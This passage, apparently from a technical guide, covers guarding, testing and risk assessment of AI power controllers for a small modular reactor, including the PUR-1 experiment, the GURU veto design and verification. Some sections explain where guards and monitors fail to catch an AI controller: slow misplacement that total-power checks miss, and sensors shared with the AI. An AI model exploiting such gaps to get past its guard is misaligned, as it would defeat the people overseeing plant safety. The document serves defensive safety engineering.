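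For this reason, the guard needs a rule for the slower rise as well as for the size of each step. Without feedback, any positive reactivity would eventually take power past the ceiling. A simple rule projects power 20 seconds ahead at its present rate of rise. If power is at 102 per cent and rising by 0.1 percentage points a second, the projection is 104 per cent and the AI keeps the rod. If it is rising by 0.2 points a second, the projection is 106 per cent, so the guard hands the rod to the backup controller, which can start pushing it in.

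Measurement error reduces the margin. If true power can be 2 percentage points above the reading, the guard has to treat a reading of 100 per cent as 102, and the limit for the jump alone falls from 0.048 to 0.029. The supervisor of PUR-1 recalls in Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) that the reactor's old analogue instruments showed power to within perhaps 5 per cent. With an error that large, the guard could not safely allow any outward step at full power.

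A complete guard for the example plant might enforce the following rules, with values that the developer would have to justify:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Block a step out that could take power above 105 per cent within ten seconds | A fast rise caused by the rod |
| Hand over if power plus 20 seconds of its present rise exceeds 105 per cent | A slower rise from earlier steps or cooler water |
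| Block a step that takes the rod outside the range assumed in the accident calculations | A weaker shutdown |
| Hand over after 60 rod movements in an hour | Wear of the rod drive |
| Hand over if the AI's proposal is late, missing or not one of the three allowed | A crash or a corrupted message |

### Isolation, one-way data and separate modules

The guard is useful only if every command from the AI goes through it. At PUR-1, for example, the control system sends measurements out through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only, to a digital twin that uses them to make predictions. According to Theos and colleagues, the twin's commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig has its own controller and one auxiliary rod, which carries neutron-absorbing indium foil. No command from the twin can reach the reactor's three control rods.

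The example plant could use the same device to send the AI readings from the protection system, since nothing could travel back to that system. The diode would not suit the path to the rod the AI controls, because commands have to get through, so that path relies on the guard instead. A remote link on that path would also need protection from attackers.

PUR-1's auxiliary rod also limits the AI because it can change reactivity only slightly, however far it moves. This physical limit needs no software and cannot crash. The example plant can use it only in part, because halving the output of a power reactor takes a much larger change in reactivity. As power falls, the fuel cools and adds reactivity, which the rod has to cancel. Xenon then builds up over the next few hours and reduces reactivity. The developer could still limit the rod drive's speed mechanically, so that no command can withdraw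 the rod faster than the safety calculations assume.

Modular design applies the same idea inside the control software. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the PUR-1 twin project at Purdue, divides a semi-autonomous controller into four modules in slides for a US microreactor research programme. The first identifies the state of the reactor, such as startup or constant power. The second selects possible actions within rule-based limits. The third predicts the result of each action, and the fourth scores the predictions and rules out any action that would exceed a safety constraint.

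Engineers can test and replace each module separately, and after a wrong action they can look up which module caused it. But the module that makes predictions is a learned model, and if it wrongly predicts that a harmful action will have a harmless result, the scoring module will approve that action. The rule-based limits on the choice of actions don't depend on the prediction, so they are the part that could support a safety claim.

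### The July 2026 experiment at PUR-1

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced a live test of remote reactor control in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). The laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue linked supercomputers in Idaho, Purdue's reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. From Idaho, the team sent movement instructions to an auxiliary rod, evened out small power fluctuations and held the reactor steady without anyone at Purdue moving a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout. The laboratory calls the test a first, while Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls it a first only for the United States.

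The published accounts do not establish whether the reinforcement-learning controller moved a rod in a real reactor. If it did, the experiment would be the closest precedent for the example plant. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the team first adjusted the reactor's power with an automatic control loop, then made the loop "further autonomous" with a reinforcement-learning model "running in software that simulates" the reactor's physics. The model may have sent commands to the real rod from that software, or it may have controlled only the simulated reactor.

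Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives another version, in which the learning model itself simulates the physics. This is probably a loose paraphrase of the laboratory's announcement. The technical paper by Theos and colleagues, dated a month later, lists reinforcement learning among the methods available for moving the auxiliary rod, but it shows results only for two conventional methods, one that corrects the difference between measured and requested power and one that uses a physics model to plan ahead.

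The safest reading is that an automatic loop moved the real auxiliary rod, and that nobody has published evidence that the learned model did. But the phrase "further autonomous" suggests that the model had some part in the live loop. A developer citing the experiment as a precedent should ask the team for the command log, which would show the program that issued each movement. UNM-ISNPS (2026), a report from a University of New Mexico institute, is clearer about its setting. It describes reinforcement-learning controllers that run on the digital twin of a sodium-cooled microreactor.

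The PUR-1 experiment provides useful evidence even though the reactor produces only about 10 kilowatts. Neutrons multiply by the same physics at 10 kilowatts as at 320 megawatts, so researchers can use it to test whether a control loop copes with delayed neutrons, network delays and imperfect sensors. Theos and colleagues measured an average delay of 390 milliseconds for encrypted transmission of up to 2,000 signals. They also found a fault that a simulation would probably have missed: the ultrasonic sensor for the auxiliary rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects and gave false readings until they moved it.

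PUR-1 stays too cool to show how the controller would behave when heat affects the reactor. In an earlier experiment that the Purdue team uses to check its model, the water near the top of the pool warmed by only about 0.2 °C an hour. Xenon also barely builds up at PUR-1's low power. The reactor has no turbine or grid connection, and the team held its power steady instead of halving it overnight. The example plant's controller would first encounter the conditions missing at PUR-1 in a simulator or at a larger reactor.

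### Three tiers of authority: the GURU design

*GURU* proposes a more elaborate guard for a small transportable reactor of about 100 kilowatts of heat. The authors work for MSBAI, the company that is developing the system. This reactor adjusts its power by turning drums at the edge of the core, each of which reflects neutrons on one side and absorbs them on the other. The design divides authority over the drums between three tiers:

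| Tier | What it does | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Proposes and ranks drum movements | None over safety |
| Grounding | Compares the AI's predictions with live measurements | Can demote a proposal when the error passes a threshold |
| Deciding | Checks the proposal with a simplified physics model | Can veto any proposal |

Before a command reached a control drum, the deciding tier would run about 100 variations of the action through the physics model. It would check the results against limits, including those on reactivity and fuel temperature, and a high ranking from the learned tier could not override a violation. If no proposal passed, a conventional protective system would take over and alert the human supervisor.

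The middle tier is meant to catch errors on out-of-distribution inputs, for which a learned model may still report high confidence. If the AI predicted a power of 80 kilowatts and the instruments measure 85, comparing the two reveals the error regardless of the reported confidence.

A physics model can account for temperature and recent operation, so it can permit a movement that a fixed limit would block unnecessarily. But it is much harder to verify than a page of rules. The company's reactor prototype combines a physics-based controller with a simplified temperature model. The separate gate that would reject unsafe commands is a research target, according to Grosvenor and colleagues. Nobody has certified the system or tested it on a reactor.

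Their evidence that such checks help comes mostly from other fields. When they switched off the rule-based layer in a program that prepares aircraft simulations, a measure of mesh quality fell from 98 to 85 per cent. This supports the general idea of checking a learned model's output with rules, but provides no failure rate for a reactor. The paper's summary also states that nuclear guidance "now requires this pattern", which is too strong because the nuclear documents behind that statement are a gap assessment and a proposed rule.

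The accuracy of the physics model matters most. The digital twin of PUR-1 predicted power with an average error of 9.2 per cent over a cycle that included startup and shutdown. A gate with errors of that size could not enforce a ceiling only 5 per cent above full power. The GURU design calls for certified error bounds on its model, and the developer would have to subtract those bounds from every limit.

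### What a guard can miss

A guard checks only for the kinds of harm its designers specified. Suppose the AI leaves its rod slightly too deep in the core every night. Total power stays on target because the conventional system moves other rods to compensate, but the fuel near the AI's rod produces less heat and fuel elsewhere produces more. A guard that checks only total power would allow every movement.

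Developers can also limit accumulated effects, such as the hours the rod spends at each depth. They can run the backup controller in parallel, without letting it act, and raise an alarm if the rod position it calculates differs from the AI's for more than an hour. This comparison catches slow errors that no single movement reveals, but it also raises alarms when the AI has found a better solution, so someone has to investigate each one.

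These extra limits appear necessary even when the AI's reward already penalises harmful behaviour. In a *GURU* experiment with simulated teams of aircraft, the controllers treated the distance between aircraft as one penalty among several, with no hard limit. From one round of training to the next, the share of successful missions rose from 56 to nearly 70 per cent, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. *GURU* concludes that separation should become a hard, independently checked constraint.

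A guard can fail more completely when it shares equipment with the AI. If both read the same power sensor and it drifts 3 points low, the AI commands too much power and the guard allows it. Separate sensors help, and sensors that work on different principles help more. For example, the guard could compare neutron readings with the heat that the coolant carries away, although the heat measurement responds more slowly.

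Software faults are harder to separate. A 2026 Idaho National Laboratory study for the NRC by Liu and Ma, cited by Grosvenor and colleagues, identifies faults shared by identical copies of a program as the main common-cause concern in digital control systems, and the use of different designs as the established defence. Separate teams could write the guard and the AI's software and run them on different hardware, but both might still rely on the same mistaken physics. If the AI's training and the guard's limits both come from a simulator that underestimates how strongly the rod affects the reaction, the AI and the guard will be wrong in the same direction. The remedy is to set the guard's limits from measurements of the rod's effect taken during commissioning.

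Bye asks what criteria would show that a system is confined, and whether there are common-cause failures that nobody has thought of. Engineers can answer part of this by tracing each of the guard's inputs, power supplies and data files to its source and listing those shared with the AI. The list will not include links that nobody knows about, which is a strong reason to keep the protection system simple and separate from both the AI and the guard.

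The backup controller can also be a weak point. If the AI controls the rod for two years without a handover, nobody will have seen the backup work at the plant in that time, and its settings may no longer suit the ageing fuel. The operator can avoid this by letting the backup control the rod for a few hours each week, which also provides an up-to-date comparison with the AI.

A plant that pays for an AI gets little use from it if the guard is too tight. Suppose each outward step adds reactivity equal to 0.01 of the delayed-neutron fraction. At full power, the ten-second limit of 0.016 allows only one such step before something has to offset the added reactivity. A conventional controller under the same limit would do about as well.

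Learned controllers may have a benefit worth measuring. In the simulations of *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they tracked the target power more closely than a conventional controller when the power readings were noisy, and with less control effort. A tight guard might block the movements that produce this gain. Limits that change with power allow more movement but make the guard slightly more complicated. At 90 per cent power, the ten-second limit is 0.049, enough for four steps.

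The developer can decide whether to include the AI by comparing two versions of the plant in the simulator, one with the guarded AI and one with the backup controller alone. If the guarded AI doesn't follow grid demand better or move the rod less, the developer should leave it out. If it helps only below 95 per cent power, the plant can use the backup controller above that level.

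## Testing an AI controller or monitor before it is connected

The guard, the backup controller and the protection system limit the harm that the AI power controller can do, but the developer still has to test whether the AI follows grid demand well and stays within the limits often enough to be worth having. Nearly all of this testing happens before the AI can send a command to the rod drive. A sensible programme has six steps, each closer to the real plant and more expensive than the one before.

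| Step | What it can reveal | What would stop the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the operating range and required behaviour | Gaps and contradictions in what people want from the AI | Nobody can say what counts as a failure |
| Assemble data | Conditions with few or no examples | Part of the operating range has no trustworthy data |
| Test in simulation | Errors in ordinary, rare and faulty conditions | The AI breaks a limit, or does no better than the conventional controller |
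| Connect the real control hardware to a simulated plant | Late outputs, mismatched units, a failed handover | The hardware selects different actions from the simulated version, or the guard fails to take over |
| Run on a test loop or research reactor | Sensor and actuator behaviour missing from the simulator | Measurements fall outside the simulator's stated error |
| Run in shadow mode at the plant | Conditions that only the plant produces | The AI often proposes steps that the guard would block |

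Developers normally return to an earlier step after a failed test. If they retrain the model, they have to repeat all the simulation tests, because training that corrects one response can make others worse.

### Specifying the range and the behaviour

The developer can specify the conditions in which the AI may operate, what must never happen in those conditions and how well the AI must perform on average, even though nobody can specify the right rod movement for every state of the example plant. For illustration, the conditions might be 50 to 100 per cent power, grid requests that change by at most 1 percentage point a minute, any power history over the past two days, and sensor errors up to a stated size. Under those conditions, power must never exceed 105 per cent and must stay within 2 percentage points of the request 95 per cent of the time. These figures are invented.

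The absolute limits need their own tests, because good average accuracy does not guarantee them. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, demonstrated this in a simulator of a pressurised water reactor. The work comes from the French reactor builder Framatome and Université Paris-Saclay. They trained neural networks to imitate a conventional optimiser, which follows grid demand by adjusting the amount of boron, a neutron absorber, in the coolant. The balance of power between the top and bottom of the core had to stay within a strict limit at all times. They ran each network through 1,000 simulated periods of 48 hours:

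| Network | Average gap from the optimiser's commands | Runs within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs processed together | 0.80% | 94.1% |
| The same, twice as large | 0.98% | 92.2% |
| Fast and slow variables processed separately | 0.78% | 97.8% |
| The same, with an added training penalty | 0.68% | 95.3% |

The network that imitated the optimiser most closely broke the limit in 47 of 1,000 two-day runs, while a slightly less accurate one broke it in 22. Even the lower rate would mean about one breach every three months of continuous load following.

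Beja-Battais and colleagues then used the same networks only to supply the optimiser's first guess. Three of the four versions kept every run within the limit, and the fourth failed in four runs. The combination took just under five minutes to get through 48 simulated hours, compared with about 20 seconds for a network alone and nearly six minutes for the optimiser alone. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (2025) also limits the AI's role, adding a learned signal to a conventional controller, and reports that the conventional part kept the system stable.

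### Data for a plant that has never run

A first-of-a-kind SMR has no operating history, but some monitors don't need it. A standard model of coolant pump may have run for years elsewhere, so engineers can train a fault detector on those records. But the power controller depends on how this particular core behaves, and until the plant runs, engineers get that information from simulators.

Simulators can produce almost unlimited data, but the data must cover the right conditions. A network that imitates an optimiser is trained only on the states the optimiser visits, and the network's own small errors can take the plant to other states. Beja-Battais and colleagues addressed this by letting each network control the simulated reactor, recording what the optimiser would have done instead, and adding 100 such runs to the original 260. The data must also account for changes in the fuel as it ages.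 A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), cites a finding that learned predictive models need retraining for new reactor conditions. The data for the example plant should therefore run from fresh fuel to the end of the fuel's life.

Engineers must also keep training and test data properly apart. If they shuffle readings taken ten seconds apart and put a fifth of them in the test set, nearly every test reading will have an almost identical neighbour in the training set. They should instead hold out whole nights of readings for testing, along with every example of some kinds of event, such as a sudden loss of the turbine.

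Rare events need deliberate attention. Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, trained a network on data from a physical loop at Texas A&M University. The data covered 3,706 one-second time steps, or about an hour of operation. The heater reached its maximum output in less than 2 per cent of the training samples, and the model made its largest errors on the heater's control signal.

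Training and test data from the same simulator share its errors. Suppose that after an evening reduction in power, xenon removes reactivity equal to the delayed-neutron fraction, but the simulator predicts 10 per cent less (invented figures). If each rod step is worth 0.01 of that fraction, the real rod has to end up about ten steps further out than the simulator predicts, ignoring temperature effects. The AI can pass every simulated test and still encounter, on its first night at the plant, combinations of power, history and rod position that never occurred in training.

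Such errors can build up along a chain of models. For their microreactor design, Grosvenor and colleagues ran a detailed neutron simulation hundreds of times at different drum angles, then fitted smooth curves through the noisy results to get a model fast enough for control. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a fast learned model on a detailed simulation, then trained the controller on the learned model. The controller kept reactivity within 0.0001 of the level at which the chain reaction just sustains itself. If the detailed simulation is wrong by ten times that amount, this result is weak evidence of how the controller would perform on a real core.

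Before the plant exists, testers can reduce the risk by varying each uncertain quantity, such as a control rod's effect or the rate of heat transfer, across its plausible range. They can also run the finished AI, unchanged, on a second simulator that a different team wrote using different methods.

### Checking the simulator against measurements

Validating a simulator means comparing its predictions with measurements that were not used to tune it. Lim and colleagues did this for the Texas A&M loop, which has three water circuits, electric heaters of up to 15.7 kilowatts in place of nuclear fuel, and a motorised dummy control rod. They modelled the loop with an established thermal-fluid code, adjusted quantities such as friction and heat loss to fit experiments, and then raised the heater power in four stages to 9.2 kilowatts. They report a mean temperature error of 1.2 °C and flow errors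 below 2.8 per cent. The agreement is good, but the tests reached only about 60 per cent of the heaters' full power.

They also built a learned version of the simulator, which simulated nearly six minutes of operation in 0.57 seconds. In one trial, it predicted a heating power 6.6 per cent too high and an electrical output 42 per cent too low. (The output is a calculated figure because the loop generates no electricity.) The learned version also predicted temperatures 2 to 4 °C below the true values. An operator who relied on these predictions would overestimate the margin to an overheating limit, although the paper describes the bias as conservative and says it improves safety margins.

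A developer can validate much of an SMR simulator piece by piece. Xenon decays at the same rate in every reactor, and existing plants provide measurements of similar fuel. The shape of the core, the flow of coolant without pumps, and how they affect each other are new, so their final validation has to wait for commissioning. Until then, the developer should attach an error band to every prediction and test the AI at both ends of that band.

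### Two controllers that did well in simulation

In December 2025, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, reported on a language model that controls a simulated pressurised water reactor. The model is small by current standards, with 360 million parameters. It receives the present and requested power and writes six numbers, which set where, when and how fast each of two groups of rods should move. The simulator carries out the command, and the team compares the final power with the request. They tested each version on 2,000 cases:

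| Training examples | Final power within 5% of the request | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% |

More data improved the model greatly, but it still had weak spots despite a headline success rate of 97.4 per cent. It succeeded in every power change of more than 10 per cent but in only 86 per cent of smaller ones, which a load-following controller makes all the time. When it moved both groups of rods at once, it succeeded in 23 of 75 attempts. Every case also started from the same rod positions. Another version, trained on two starting positions, came within 5 per cent in 99.6 per cent of cases from one and 90.3 per cent from the other, with a worst miss of 21.2 per cent.

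The model gives a single command and receives no readings afterwards, so it can't correct itself, although Lee and colleagues call their tests "closed-loop". It beat conventional methods working under the same restriction, the better of which succeeded in 75.8 per cent of cases, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these methods do not represent the best conventional control. The reported worst error of below 2 per cent cannot be right if 53 of the 2,000 cases missed by more than 5 per cent. The model also performed well on a second simulator, but only after the team had retrained it on that simulator, so this result tests the training method and not the finished controller. Lee and colleagues state that their results do not cover sensor faults or abnormal conditions and do not establish that the controller is safe to deploy.

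A controller that performs better in a short test can perform worse in a longer one. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* simulated the Holos-Quad, a gas-cooled microreactor whose power is controlled by eight rotating drums. The learned controller tracked short changes in demand more closely than a conventional one. Over 300 minutes, when xenon became the main influence, the conventional controller was more accurate, although the learned one stayed within 1 per cent despite having trained only on short runs. Even 300 minutes is too short for the example plant, whose rod movements depend on the past day's operation. The simulator also treated the whole core as a single point, so it could not show the imbalance between top and bottom that the Framatome networks handled poorly.

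### Why nobody can test every case

If the AI power controller had ten inputs and testers tried each at only five levels, there would be 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute of computing each, a single processor would need about 18.6 years. A thousand processors would finish in a week, but with ten levels per input they would need 19 years. Five levels are also coarse. Between 50 and 100 per cent power, they are 12.5 percentage points apart, so the tests could miss a fault at 81 per cent. Covering the plant's recent history would add far more cases, because five possible power levels in each of the past 24 hours give about 60 million billion different days.

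**Random sampling** is the simplest alternative. Testers draw days at random from a realistic mix of grid requests, fuel ages and sensor errors, and count the failures. This gives a fair estimate of the failure rate for that mix, however many inputs the system has. But if a fault appears on only one day in 10,000, testing 1,000 random days has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

**Adversarial search** deliberately looks for failures. Testers might simulate 100 random days, keep the ten on which power came closest to 105 per cent, slightly alter the timing of the grid requests and the drift of the sensors, and repeat. After a few dozen rounds, the search may find a day on which power exceeds the limit. The search would soon concentrate on the language model's two-group movements, which made up less than 4 per cent of a random sample.

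The failures found do not give a failure rate, because the search picked unlikely days. Some will also turn out to result from a flaw in the simulator. A search that finds nothing may have missed failures under conditions it did not cover.

### Bounding a network's output by proof

Formal verification covers a whole range of inputs by mathematics instead of trying them one at a time. Take a toy network with two inputs: *d*, the number of percentage points by which power exceeds the request, and *v*, the trend in power in points per minute. It has two neurons, *A* and *B*, and a score *S*:

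*A* = max(0, *d* + *v*)

*B* = max(0, 2*d* + *v*)

*S* = 0.5 + *A* − *B*

The network moves the rod out if *S* is above zero. The developer wants to prove that it never does so when *d* is between 1 and 5 and *v* is between −1 and 1.

The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. *A* lies between 0 and 6 and *B* between 1 and 11, so *S* can be no more than 0.5 + 6 − 1 = 5.5. This bound proves nothing, because it combines the largest *A* with the smallest *B*, and no single input produces both. The solution is to divide the range into 200 smaller boxes, each 0.2 wide in each direction, and bound *S* in each one. The highest of these bounds is −0.1, so the network never moves the rod out anywhere in the range, including between the points a tester might have tried.

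Practical tools are less crude because they track how each neuron depends on the inputs. In this example, that gives *S* = 0.5 − *d* directly, without boxes. One such tool is alpha-beta-CROWN, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying it to controllers.

The first obstacle is size. Dividing each of ten inputs into ten parts creates ten billion boxes to check. The better tools avoid most of that work, but they still have to split cases wherever a neuron might be either on or off, and in the worst case each such neuron doubles the work. They can realistically handle a controller with a few hundred neurons, but not a language model with 360 million parameters, at least over a useful range of inputs.

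Sensor error narrows the range of true power that the proof covers. If the power reading can be wrong by 1 point, it is certain to fall between 1 and 5 points above the request only when true power is 2 to 4 points above it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses this problem of proving a controller safe when its measurement of the system's state is uncertain.

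The toy proof covers only which action the network selects. To prove that reactor power stays below 105 per cent, engineers have to combine the network with equations for the plant and calculate every state the two could reach together. The AI makes 8,640 selections a day. If each calculation overstated the range of possible states by 0.1 per cent, the range after a day would be more than 5,000 times too wide. A stable plant draws nearby states together, which offsets some of this growth, but it is still much easier to prove a limit holds for a few minutes than for a xenon cycle.

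A proof of this second kind also depends entirely on the plant equations. If they understate the rod's effect, the proof is mathematically valid but does not apply to the real reactor. The narrower proof about the network's selections does not depend on these equations, and it holds as long as the plant installs exactly the network that engineers verified. For now, that makes it more useful in a safety argument.

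### Faulty sensors and unfamiliar inputs

Testers should repeat their simulations with every kind of sensor fault the plant could have, because each affects a controller differently: a reading may drift, freeze, jump, arrive late or become noisy. The Holos-Quad controllers coped well with random noise, which averages out over time. A slow drift doesn't average out, so it can lead a controller to hold the wrong power for hours while every reading looks normal. Chatzidakis and his team at Purdue tested their semi-autonomous controller with both increased noise and a small constant bias. He notes that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well such models learn to recognise them.

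The AI also needs to recognise out-of-distribution inputs so that it can hand over control of the rod. The Purdue controller includes autoencoders, networks that compress a set of readings and try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar readings accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the readings are unfamiliar. Testers can check such a detector by withholding one kind of event, such as a stuck valve, from its training and counting how often it flags that event.

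The detector's threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. If the detector checks the inputs before each of the AI's 3.2 million selections a year and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, the AI hands over control of its rod unnecessarily about 320 times a year. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more inputs that really are abnormal. A detector that learned what is normal from a faulty simulator will also raise alarms constantly at the real plant. Those alarms are inconvenient, but they reveal the simulator's fault, which is much better than discovering it through a trip.

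### What explanations of outputs add

Several methods estimate which inputs led a model to an output. One common method, SHAP, compares the outputs with and without each input in many combinations and gives every input a share of the credit. Chatzidakis reports that SHAP can identify which signal is the source of false data. These methods can also expose a bad shortcut. If SHAP showed that the power controller relied mainly on the time of day, the developer would know that the controller had memorised the usual evening reduction and might fail on an unusual one.

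A plausible explanation of a controller's output is not evidence that it behaves correctly, because a controller can rely on the right variables and still move too far or too late. Beja-Battais and colleagues examined which variables most influenced their networks and found that boron concentration and the fast-changing variables ranked highest, as reactor physics would suggest. This pattern was especially clear in the versions that processed fast and slow variables separately, yet those versions broke the safety limit in 22 and 47 of 1,000 runs.

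Explanations in words need more caution. The Texas A&M team connected a commercial language model to their loop so that operators could ask, for example, whether it was safe to raise power. The program gives the model live readings and an electrical output, which it calculates as a fixed 45 per cent of the heater power. The model's answer may be fluent and well reasoned, but if that assumption is wrong, the answer may be wrong too, and its wording would not reveal the error.

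Testers can check an explanation of an AI controller's action by changing the stated cause and seeing whether the action changes. If the explanation is that the controller inserted a control rod because coolant temperature was rising, they can rerun the same moment with a steady temperature. If the controller still inserts the rod, the explanation was wrong.

### Real hardware, test loops and research reactors

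In the fourth step, testers install the trained network on the computer that will run it at the plant and connect that computer to a simulated reactor. They first replay recorded inputs and check that the computer selects the same actions as the original program. They then unplug a cable, delay a message by 12 seconds, and stop the AI's program in the middle of a power change, confirming each time that the guard transfers control of the rod to the backup controller. These tests catch mundane faults, such as one program sending temperatures in Celsius to another that reads them as Fahrenheit.

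Test loops add real pumps, pipes and sensors. The Texas A&M loop reads its main sensors ten times a second. Conventional industrial controllers handle its safety interlocks, and a separate computer runs the more complex programs. Lim and colleagues used their network to forecast temperatures and control signals ten seconds ahead, then compared the forecasts with recordings. The typical temperature error was 1.42 °C, and the control signals were off by nearly 3 per cent on average. This comparison shows that the network can predict what the existing controls did, but not how the loop would behave under the network's own commands, because its errors would then change the conditions it has to respond to.

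Research reactors allow testing with a real chain reaction. The Purdue project trains its models on physics simulations and live data from PUR-1, and aims to test semi-autonomous control on the reactor itself. No published result yet shows a learned model moving a control rod there.

Neither the loop in Texas nor PUR-1 shows how heat and neutrons affect each other in a power reactor, because the loop has no neutrons and PUR-1 produces almost no heat. A developer without access to a larger test reactor will first observe that interaction in the SMR itself.

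### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI receives live readings from the plant and proposes a rod movement every ten seconds, but the conventional controller moves the rod. Engineers record the proposals and count how many the guard would have blocked. Each day they also compare the plant's behaviour with the simulator's predictions, which provides the first validation data from the reactor the AI will control.

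Shadow mode tests a monitor such as the pump-fault predictor almost completely, because the predictor's alarms would not affect the pump anyway. The test is limited by the number of real pump faults, since at four a year, six months will provide about two.

The test is less complete for a controller because the plant responds to the conventional controller, not the AI. If the AI proposes moving a control rod out one step and the conventional controller leaves it still, the next reading reflects the rod staying still. An error that would build up slowly over many of the AI's own rod movements therefore cannot appear. Engineers can partly make up for this by copying the plant's state into the simulator each evening, letting the AI control the simulated reactor overnight, and comparing the result with what the real plant did.

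The number of proposals can also give false confidence. Three months in shadow mode produce nearly 780,000 proposals, but those made ten seconds apart are almost the same test, and the period includes only about 90 evening reductions. The plant should therefore stay in shadow mode until it has been through the conditions in the specification, including old fuel and the fastest permitted change in demand, even if that takes longer than scheduled. Some of those conditions may not occur for more than a year. The developer can ask the grid operator for planned power changes to test others sooner, or can limit the AI to conditions the plant has already been through.

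## Estimating how often the AI and the protected plant will fail

Tests and shadow mode produce counts, such as 22 limit breaches in 1,000 simulated runs. To judge whether the plant is safe enough, engineers turn these counts into rates and combine them with the failure rates of the guard, the protection system and other equipment. They do this in a *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), a calculation of how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. AI is hard to include in a PRA because a newly trained network has no failure records, unlike relays and pumps, which have decades of them.

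### Targets per demand and per hour

A protection system waits for a demand, so engineers give it a target probability of failure per demand. A control system acts all the time, so its target is a number of dangerous failures per hour. The standard IEC 61508, which many industries use for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, the 2026 study by Liu and Ma that Grosvenor and colleagues cite, lists the bands:

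| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. At the same level, a function the plant needs once a year therefore fails about as often as one it needs continuously.

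For standby equipment, the probability of failure when needed also depends on how soon someone notices a fault. If faults occur at a rate λ per hour and staff check every *T* hours, the equipment is out of action for about λ*T*/2 of the time. The NRC study quotes a failure probability for a digital processor of 0.00086 when staff test it every 31 days and 0.000014 when they check it every 12 hours. For the same reason, an AI trip function is more likely to fail when needed if its faults stay hidden.

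A PRA starts from an initiating event, such as an unwanted rise in power, and multiplies its yearly frequency by the probability that each successive layer of protection fails. In this calculation, the AI power controller is a source of initiating events, and the AI trip function is one of the layers. The pump-fault predictor affects the result indirectly, by changing the failure rate of any pumps that technicians no longer inspect.

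### Whether an AI component has a failure probability

In 2024, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They also warned that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety.

Conventional software posed this problem before AI did. A relay wears out at an unpredictable time, but a frozen network, like most conventional software, gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Drawing on a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry research body, the NRC study describes a dispute over whether the probability of a software fault can be quantified. Many engineers say it cannot, because the fault causes a failure every time its trigger occurs. Risk analysts estimate a probability anyway, from data, models or expert judgement.

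The analysts' position is workable if the probability describes how often the plant produces the conditions that trigger a failure. The probability then depends on both the AI and its operating conditions. A controller that mishandles cold feedwater at 60 per cent power will fail more often if grid demand repeatedly brings the plant to that level, so a vendor can't apply one plant's failure rate to another without comparing their operating conditions.

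Later work qualifies the regulators' statement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) presents a statistical method for assessing classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The method counts false positives and false negatives separately, then calculates the greatest doubt a sceptical assessor could still hold after seeing the results. It could in principle apply to an AI trip function, which makes the same two kinds of error, false trips and missed trips.

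But the method assumes that each classification is an independent demand drawn from a stable mix of conditions. Decisions made ten seconds apart in the same reactor are not independent, and the mix changes as the fuel ages. The method can bound the failure probability of some AI components, but only on assumptions that a reactor developer would struggle to defend. Although this method exists, Adelard left failure frequency out of its 2026 risk table.

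### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent demand, it passes *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim that *p* is below a bound *b* with 99 per cent confidence, testers need enough demands that a system exactly at the bound would have at most a 1 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − *b*)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *b*), or about 4.6 / *b*.

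| Claimed bound on failures per demand | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If a real demand occurs once every two years, a protection system would take about 9,200 years to encounter 4,603 of them. Testers instead feed simulated sensor signals into the real equipment. If each test takes ten minutes, running 46,050 tests on one rig takes 320 days, which is expensive but possible.

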